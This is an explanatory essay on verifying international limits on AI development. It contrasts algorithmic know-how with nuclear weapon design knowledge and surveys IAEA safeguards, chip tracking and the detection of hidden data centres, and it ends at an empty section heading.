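# Verifying limits on AI when the decisive input is ideas, compared with nuclear weapon design knowledge

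## What verification counts and why algorithms are hard to declare

Verification means checking, through inspection, measurement or other evidence, that a party is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union developed much of today's practice during the Cold War, when neither would give up weapons on the other's word. Researchers now want to apply verification to artificial intelligence. An international agreement might, for example, cap the size of AI systems or require safety tests before a powerful system is widely used. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept such limits without evidence that the others were keeping them.

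Inspectors can gather some of that evidence, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised computer chips, which they can find and count. But AI also improves through better methods, which are ideas. A nuclear weapon similarly needs both fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) and design knowledge, the information and skill that turn the material into a working weapon. Arms control has long involved counting the material but has mostly not covered the knowledge.

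### Declaration, inspection, response

Most verification is a cycle that starts with a declaration, a party's own formal account of what it holds or does. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the regular exchange of such data as the foundation of the system negotiators built in the 1980s. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location, and the accounts covered every item from its first entry until it was destroyed or converted.

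Inspectors then check a selection of the entries. They arrive at short notice at one of many declared sites and compare what they find with the list, or they watch the gate of a missile factory and count what comes out. Governments also use their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, known as national technical means. According to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London verification centre VERTIC, the system needs only a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. Because a government cannot tell which site the inspectors will visit next, it runs some risk of being caught if it cheats.

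Politics largely determines what happens after a suspicious finding. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the US–Russian treaties had no independent body to rule on violations. Each government judged the data for itself, took its doubts to a joint commission and could leave the treaty as a last resort. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. The Soviet government argued for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The commission could not settle a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019.

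The cycle works best on things that are scarce, countable, slow to make and visible, and negotiators have often chosen what to limit for that reason. The large US–Soviet treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and limited warheads only indirectly, through counting rules. This was partly strategic, since a warhead in storage cannot take part in a surprise attack, but the first stage of a long-range missile is also much easier to verify than a warhead. Visibility also shaped the 1963 test ban. The two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground testing alone.

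Counting is easiest when the permitted number is zero, because any missile an inspector finds is then a violation. UNIDIR and VERTIC report that this encouraged negotiators to ban intermediate-range missiles outright. Scarcity also helps, because inspectors have fewer places to watch. Industry uses far too many relevant chemicals for anyone to follow them all, so the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty settled for three lists with different degrees of checking. Inspectors get many chances to notice a forbidden object before it matters if it takes years to build, but practically none if it takes an afternoon. Fissile material can be counted, is scarce and takes a long time to produce, which is why safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), follow the material.

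### Chips, data and algorithms

The three main inputs to modern AI are data, algorithms and compute. To train a model, developers run a large body of data, such as text, images or recorded solutions to problems, through it on many chips. The chips adjust the model's internal numbers little by little until its output improves. Algorithms are the methods that govern training: how the model is laid out, how each adjustment works, and how developers pick and clean the data. Compute is the computing power used to train the model and later to run it.

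The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for ten million seconds, a little under four months, and each chip performs 500 trillion (5 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second, the total is 10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁷ = 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a reporting duty or a ban applies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a threshold as a stand-in for danger. They would rather tie permission to evidence that a system is safe, but they consider the science of AI safety too immature for that.

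Compute suits the verification cycle well. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that the most capable systems need it, that large data centres are physically detectable, and that governments can measure computing resources and withhold chips. The board also notes that few companies control the supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share, according to the board.

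The trouble is that a better algorithm can take the place of chips. Suppose an engineer at the same company finds a training method that reaches the old performance with half the operations. The company can now get its previous result from 5,000 chips. Or it can keep all 10,000 running and get a result that would earlier have taken 20,000. A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expresses this as a product:

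effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

In the example, that is 2 × 5 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector could look for ten thousand extra chips, which have to be made in a factory, housed in a building and supplied with power, whereas the new method only changes some files. If a treaty banned training runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would comply and still have the system the ban was meant to prevent.

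The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, by several-fold a year on most estimates. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though the name may be slightly misleading. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, and that another large part comes from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The distinction between data and algorithms matters less for verification, because a good recipe for cleaning or generating data is also know-how and spreads as easily as an algorithm.

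### What counts as an algorithmic insight

An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, sorts these insights by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training itself, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Others apply after a model's main training, such as using human ratings to steer it towards more helpful answers. Still others apply when the model is in use, such as compressing its numbers so that it needs less memory, or prompting it to reason step by step. A compute threshold can miss methods that work after the main training run, because they can make a system more capable while adding little to the total compute used in training.

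Insights also vary in size. Gradient clipping, a common trick that caps each adjustment to keep training stable, takes a few lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in near-ordinary language). A complete custom-built training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. But size is a poor guide to value. The transformer has been as consequential as any insight in the field, and experts the RAND team consulted thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call.

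RAND's definition covers novel know-how that "materially" improves AI systems, and excludes raw datasets, finished models and anything already public. That is precise enough for a company deciding what to guard, but a treaty would need a more precise definition. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe clear definitions of the controlled items as one of the keys to successful verification, and two engineers could easily disagree about whether a 3% saving is material.

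### Why an insight resists declaration

Arms control accounting starts with an inventory and records later changes against it. Insights have no physical stock to count. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as held in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and human expertise. Part of that expertise is tacit knowledge, skill learned by doing or from colleagues, which written instructions do not fully convey. An inspector might confirm that a declared method exists and works as stated. Showing that the declaration is complete is a separate task, and it is hard even for physical programmes. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA needed access at any time and to any place to reconstruct past activities and satisfy itself that the declaration was complete. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for several thousand researchers and what they remember.

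Copying also leaves the original in place. Material accounts add what came in to the starting stock and subtract what went out to get what should be there now. This works for missiles because one that leaves through the factory's monitored gate is no longer inside. When an engineer takes a method to a new job, the old employer still has it, so the accounts never show anything missing. Disarmament can't be verified for the same reason. Inspectors under the intermediate-range treaty could verify that missiles had been destroyed, but nobody can verify that a laboratory's staff have forgotten a method.

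Ideas are harder to detect than nuclear material or data centres. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays that instruments can pick up from a few metres away, and a data centre draws a great deal of power. An idea gives off no signal until someone uses it, and even then only sometimes. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its answers and its speed, and they quickly noticed when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. A subtle training trick may leave no obvious trace in the finished product, but the signs that other ideas leave when used are some help to an inspector who already has access to the chips.

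Describing an insight to an inspector gives it away. Warhead inspections have a milder version of this problem, because warhead designs are secret. Engineers have spent decades developing information barriers, devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only whether the reading falls within an agreed range. No treaty has used one yet, but the approach makes sense because an instrument can test the radiation without anyone seeing the design. A compact algorithm has nothing to measure apart from the design itself. A company that declared its best training method in enough detail for a meaningful check would have taught it to the inspectors, and perhaps to the rival governments that sent them.

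Nobody can list an insight before its discovery, but a treaty could still cover it by defining what is banned by its properties, as treaties often do. The ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres applied to missiles that no one had yet designed. A treaty on algorithms could cover, for instance, any new method that cuts training compute by a factor of ten. But someone would have to run the method to find out whether it qualified, and the result can depend on the size of the test. In an experiment by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer would therefore have met the tenfold threshold only in the larger test. Both tests used a tiny fraction of the compute used in commercial training.

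### Ideas and model weights

Insights are harder to contain than model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are also information, and a thief can copy and run them without removing the original, but they are stored in a file with a size and a location. A company can keep that file on a few guarded servers and off its employees' laptops. Scher and Thiergart discuss ways for inspectors to check that the weights they test are the same ones the company has in use, and they suggest locking the weights inside a data centre and then watching it closely. A method that dozens of engineers need to know to do their jobs cannot be confined this way.

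Stolen weights work immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. An insight produces nothing by itself, yet it can improve every model its new owner trains from then on, provided that owner has the chips, data and engineers to use it. This dependence on other inputs is probably the most useful fact for designing a verification regime, though the dependence weakens as methods become more efficient. Weights and insights are also not fully separate, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

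Scher and Thiergart consider algorithmic progress one of the core difficulties of verifying any agreement on AI. Governments have four main options when they can count the material but not the ideas. They can monitor the chips and leave ideas alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they want to check that declared uses of large-scale compute are what their owners say and that no undeclared ones exist. Governments can go further and restrict AI research itself, with inspectors in the laboratories. They can try to keep the important algorithms secret, so that fewer people can exploit them. Or they can assume that the ideas will spread whatever anyone does, and focus on preparing for the consequences or deterring the worst uses.

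## How nuclear arms control dealt with weapon design knowledge

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its government expected that to change. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on how to control the technology, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and three industrial executives. They spent seven weeks on a paper that historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report helps explain why nuclear arms control came to focus on controlling nuclear material.

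### Why the 1946 plan rested on uranium

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the most obvious scheme, a ban on nuclear weapons enforced by inspectors. Making fuel for a power station takes largely the same steps as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owner intended. The report cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also need to know where scientists, and probably students, worked. The group thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and doubted that talented people would want a job looking for bad faith. They also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind technically, and inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they don't know about.

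The consultants believed that control was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be used, but only by someone who already has uranium. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions, and in 1946 the ores had little other commercial use. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

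The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made fissile material. Any mine that someone else opened would be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. A total ban on missiles makes inspection easier in the same way, because any missile that inspectors find is a violation.

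The consultants pointed out that competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics, and they believed that attempts to stop people from inquiring always fail and bring repression. They expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years whatever anyone did. They estimated that learning the secret theory might save a rival a year or so, or conceivably no significant time, and that the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years. They admitted that they could not estimate this reliably without knowing the rival's plans.

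The Acheson-Lilienthal Report listed research and development in atomic explosives among the activities too dangerous to leave to individual nations, along with mining, enrichment and plutonium production. The international Authority it proposed would do that research itself, partly so that it would recognise new dangers when they appeared. Yet the only systematic inspection in the plan was of raw materials. A government whose physicists secretly designed bombs would have broken the rules, but the plan relied on that government having no uranium to build them.

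### From the 1946 plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union blocked a modified version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, and countries went on to build their own reactors and enrichment plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allowed countries to keep such plants. It recognised five states as having nuclear weapons. The other members promised never to make them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear activities. This was fairly close to the arrangement the consultants had called hopeless, in which countries ran dangerous plants themselves and inspectors watched them.

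Verification continued to focus on nuclear material, though. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two reasons for this focus. Getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

The record is better than the consultants would have predicted. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version of the system, in which a state also accepts an additional protocol that gives inspectors much easier access to undeclared sites. The older version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq, which nearly built a weapon while inspectors were visiting. All the known programmes that inspectors missed were exposed or ended before they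 produced a weapon. That is reassuring, but the count can't include programmes nobody has discovered. The system also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, so the inspectors' own counting deserves only part of the credit.

### How inspectors count material

A government first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. For each facility it also files what the IAEA calls "design information", which covers the building's layout, where the material is kept and how it moves through the plant. The term does not refer to weapon design. Inspectors compare the plans with the finished building and can return to check again for as long as the facility exists.

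The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives the name "material unaccounted for" to any gap between the books and the measured stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 190 kg left. If the measured stock is 189.4 kg, then 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. Every measurement has some error, so the IAEA asks whether error alone could explain the gap. With a standard error of 0.5 kg, a gap within three standard errors, or 1.5 kg, would give the agency no reason to conclude that material was missing. Accounts become less informative as the error grows, which is one reason the IAEA does not rely on them alone.

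Inspectors also check the operator's figures with their own instruments. They count neutrons, read the gamma-ray spectrum, send small samples to a laboratory in Austria, or look for the blue glow that spent fuel gives off under water. They rarely measure everything. The glossary has a formula for how many items to pick:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the risk the agency will accept of missing a loss, and D is the number of containers someone would have to empty to obtain an amount that matters. If there are 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and 8 kg is the amount that matters, then D is 4. For a 90% chance of picking at least one emptied container, β is 0.1, and the formula gives 44 containers to check after rounding up. If 4 kg were the amount that mattered, D would be 2 and the inspectors would have to check 69. The inspectors therefore can't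 plan the visit until someone has decided what amount matters.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Some seals are loops of wire or optical fibre with unique markings, and others contain electronics that log every opening. If a seal is intact, inspectors can generally trust their earlier measurement of what is behind it. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that, after the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said returning inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Even without access, the agency could say quite precisely what it was looking for. It estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the conflict, though Iran had not told it how much survived or where it was.

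IAEA safeguards are a large but manageable operation. In 2024 the agency worked at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

### The significant quantity

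The IAEA calls the amount that matters a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would have to be enriched further for use in a weapon. If all of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

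Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency uses these figures to plan how often to inspect. People often mistake them for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. Moore thinks the system arguably has a gap if someone can make a weapon from less than the official amount.

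Inspectors also need to know how fast someone could use stolen material. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components would take seven to ten days, while starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The agency aims to detect a loss in time to respond. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said its goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, but its check in Iran was already overdue at the time of the report.

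The glossary's conversion times are for a state that has already built, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon and has practised the manufacturing steps. Inspectors therefore assume that a country knows enough to make a bomb, and set their schedule accordingly, instead of trying to find out how much it knows. This is a sensible way to handle something they can't measure, but it only works because a country with that knowledge still needs nuclear material to make a bomb.

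### Secrecy as national law

Governments protected design knowledge mainly through their own secrecy laws. In the United States, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a few months after the Acheson–Lilienthal report, creating a category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and kept the category in revised form. The current definition, which Muth's *Open-Source Nukes* quotes from a government security manual, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

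Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas a document normally becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". In principle, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home from library books has created a state secret and may not publish it.

The government tried to enforce this in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March a federal judge barred publication. Such orders are very rare in American law, which usually lets the press publish and face any penalties afterwards. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter on the same subject by another amateur, Charles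 Hansen. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

The law had held back one known text for about six months, and it failed as soon as a second person published similar conclusions. The case's implications for born secrecy in general are less clear, because no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. The case is also weak evidence about how well secrecy protects engineering details, because Morland had described general principles, which are far from a design that someone could build.

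A secrecy law is also of no use as verification, because it binds only people within one country's reach and gives that country's rivals no assurance. Muth, a law lecturer, would give up most of the secrecy. He argues for publishing tested designs of simple fission weapons and relying on the scarcity of fissile material, since knowledge spreads every year while uranium becomes no more common. He also thinks secrecy pushes governments into clandestine experiments that endanger people nearby. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified government records, agrees that access to material is the most significant barrier but finds it hard to fault officials for protecting designs as well. The Archive's position seems stronger, because if material accounting fails and fissile material goes missing,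 the lack of a tested design may be the only thing that delays its use.

### The promise not to help

The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers know-how indirectly. The states with nuclear weapons promise not to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to make them, and the other members promise not to seek or receive such help, which includes advice and drawings as well as equipment. But the treaty's inspections apply to nuclear material, and inspectors don't check whether anyone has given advice. A government that suspects such a breach has to rely on its own intelligence services.

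The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan exploited this gap, selling Libya enrichment equipment and supplying it with weapon drawings. Western intelligence services, not IAEA inspectors, exposed the trade. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having produced the material for a bomb, so it could not have built one from the drawings.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many countries would follow France, which had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960. Analysts called this the Nth country problem. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, decided to test how far a newcomer could get without secret information. The National Security Archive has published the parts of the results that the government has released.

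The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use only published literature and unclassified computing and technical support from the laboratory. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that no expert's reaction could give away the answer.

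Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work that the laboratory had expected to take a year. A hypothetical test of their design followed in April 1967. Only after their last briefing at Livermore did they learn the result from James Frank, the weapon designer who edited their report. He told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Because of the born-secret rule, the physicists had needed security clearances to read public books and draw conclusions from them, and the government still withholds their bibliography.

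This is good evidence that secrecy about basic designs is a weak barrier against a capable state. But Frank, who put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, did not think any three physicists could have done it. The team also had a weapons laboratory's computers and knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not. The experiment tested whether a small team could produce a design that experts found convincing, but nobody built the device.

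The report's cost estimates may be as informative as its main result. An appendix estimated that the plants for producing the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff, whereas the design had taken two or three people.

### Test bans as a limit on proof

A country with a weapon design may still want to test whether it works. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, and a later treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped their size. A comprehensive ban from 1996 has never entered into force because some of the states required to ratify it have not done so. According to Baker, about 300 sensor stations monitor for explosions and sample the air for particles.

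Nuclear test bans leave designers free to think, calculate and draw, but prohibit the explosive tests that would show whether a design works. Because these explosions can be detected from far away, a test ban is the closest thing in nuclear arms control to a verifiable limit on knowledge.

How much a test ban restrains a country depends on what the country wants to build. Dobson and Selden considered their fission design credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". If they were right, a test ban does little to stop a first, crude weapon and much more to stop a newcomer from moving on to hydrogen bombs. The established powers kept the results of the hundreds of tests they had run before they stopped.

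### Whether the knowledge could be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that making nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. In the National Security Archive's summary of the argument, senior colleagues review a designer's proposals using judgement gained from experience. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of this knowledge would be lost. Nuclear weapons could then be partly uninvented, because a later generation would need more than the old documents to make them again.

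Frank had said something similar in the 1960s. He recalled the popular belief after the war that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect real understanding to be much harder to transfer.

The Soviet case is often cited in support. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. However, the reactor that made the Soviet plutonium only began operating in 1948, so a shortage of material could explain most of the delay, and it is hard to say how much was due to missing skill.

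The Nth Country Experiment is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Three newcomers recreated a basic design on paper in a few years, which suggests that a lost design would not stay lost for long if someone wanted it back. MacKenzie and Spinardi were concerned with the wider craft of producing weapons that people trust, which the experiment did not test. Their argument supports the idea that the need for know-how slows proliferation and that know-how can fade. But know-how fades only if people stop practising, so this would help with AI only during a long halt in research.

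### Which conditions an AI chip meets

Governments could leave weapon design knowledge uncounted because it is useless without fissile material. Physical constraints keep this material scarce, and the amount needed for a weapon barely changes. AI chips partly fit this description.

Algorithms depend on chips, so a company with excellent training methods but no computing power is in much the same position as Libya with its drawings. That dependence is weaker once a model has been trained. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium, but a trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy and run on far fewer chips than the training took. An inspection after the training run may therefore come too late.

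Advanced chips are also scarce, but mainly because very few companies can make them. Uranium-235 is scarce in nature, making up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and technology can't change that fraction. Chips consist mostly of silicon, which is as common as the clay that worried the consultants in 1946. The small number of chipmakers is a serious obstacle today, and a rival government might need many years and a great deal of money to overcome it, but it could succeed.

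It is also harder to tell what chips are for once inspectors have found them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, so inspectors who find highly enriched uranium anywhere have reason to ask why it is there. A stock of AI chips doesn't give them the same reason, because the same chips can forecast the weather, recommend videos or train a dangerous model. Seals also help less with chips, because plutonium can stay sealed for years, whereas a chip is useful only while running and can switch tasks within seconds.

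The largest difference is in the required amount. Moore quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman's observation that the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already gave 25 kg as the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. The figure is the same today. The disputed figures for plutonium differ by about a factor of two. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants at Oak Ridge used. The 1946 consultants had warned that the great size of those plants was "not a law of nature". Better centrifuges make the material easier to produce, but a bomb still needs about as much of it.

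Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability. If that requirement fell threefold a year, a training run that took 10,000 chips would take about 1,100 after two years and about 40 after five. In the IAEA's sampling formula, this would be like the 8 kg shrinking every year until a single container held that amount. Inspectors who wanted a 90% chance of detecting its diversion would then have to open 90 of the 100 containers.

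Baker, who is fairly optimistic about verifying AI agreements through chips, accepts that any compute threshold would ideally come down as algorithms improve. Each reduction would cover more data centres and more owners. The IAEA's experience suggests that regular reductions would be hard to negotiate, because its members find even one change to a significant quantity politically charged.

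## The view that inspectors should monitor chips and leave ideas alone

Most detailed proposals for verifying an AI agreement follow the nuclear example and focus on hardware. Their supporters accept that better algorithms matter, but argue that an algorithm has no effect until someone runs it, and that running it on the scale of the leading AI companies takes thousands of advanced chips. On this view, inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are being used for would not need to keep track of who has had which idea.

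The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies besides TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that three companies make the fast memory that goes with the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Large numbers of installed chips are also hard to overlook. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the most advanced AI development, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It compares the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city.

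In his 2023 study of the nuclear record, Baker argued that governments had already managed the main difficulties that checking chips would involve. Nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their weapon bases were. By his rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards do, provided that nobody could use ordinary consumer chips to get around the rules. His argument depended on engineers first developing ways to check chips without exposing the work on them, and on governments starting with a limited system they could later expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections, for example, at first covered only research reactors.

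### Counting chips from the factory onward

In the count Scher and Thiergart describe, each chip factory would register with an international body, and inspectors or cameras would confirm how many chips it made. Every company that packaged, shipped or stored the chips would document the transfer, and the final owner would enter the chips' location in a registry. Inspectors would then visit the data centre, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras to show that no chips left the building.

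Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up the registry and basic inspections within about a year using existing technology. No international registry exists yet. A more automatic method would check a chip's location by having several servers at known places each send it a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone can extract the key and put it in another device. Scher and Thiergart expected chips secure enough to resist a government to take at least two years to develop.

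Chips already in use are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. Most of these probably do ordinary work for owners nobody has bothered to identify. But a million chips, each performing 500 trillion useful operations a second, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days if someone could make them work together. The MIRI draft would have officials search several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors for the untraced chips.

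### Finding undeclared data centres

If every new chip went straight into the registry, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site that large needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, because it comes largely from one image-recognition program that found every site above that size and missed the four below it. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice.

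Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied groups of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under the MIRI draft. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a steady load; in one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six did. As a precedent, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity in the early 2010s at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 chips. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the readings on customers' meters, and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

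Chips that share a meter with a large factory or office are harder to pick out, so inspectors would have to visit some of the candidate sites. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips. Inspectors can make fewer visits if the hidden run needs more sites, by the same reasoning as in the IAEA's sampling formula. The table gives Parshall's estimates for a 95% chance of finding at least one site with hidden chips within two years, if every visit to such a site uncovers them.

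| Size of the hidden training run | Sites needed, with 16 chips each | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the largest number in the table is feasible. But if a better algorithm cut the compute needed for a dangerous system to a tenth, then by the table's figures inspectors would have to make nine or ten times as many visits to have the same chance of catching it.

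Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data, and does not consider power that owners generate off the grid. The method therefore suits a government policing companies on its own territory. It would help much less against a foreign government that was hiding a data centre and controlled the meters. Scher and Thiergart address that sort of opponent, and advise relying mainly on tracking the chips, with the search for hidden sites as a supplement.

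### Declaring large training runs

An agreement could also require developers to report a large training run before it begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body, and the company renting out the chips would check the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible, and it requires no new hardware. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China that would allow training runs of any size, as long as developers declared those above a threshold and accepted monitoring.

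Some domestic laws already use thresholds of this kind. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which uses training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. An American executive order of 2023 did something similar until President Trump revoked it. Such laws give a regulator information about companies it can already compel to answer, but they don't give a rival government any way to check on those companies.

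### Checking what known chips are doing

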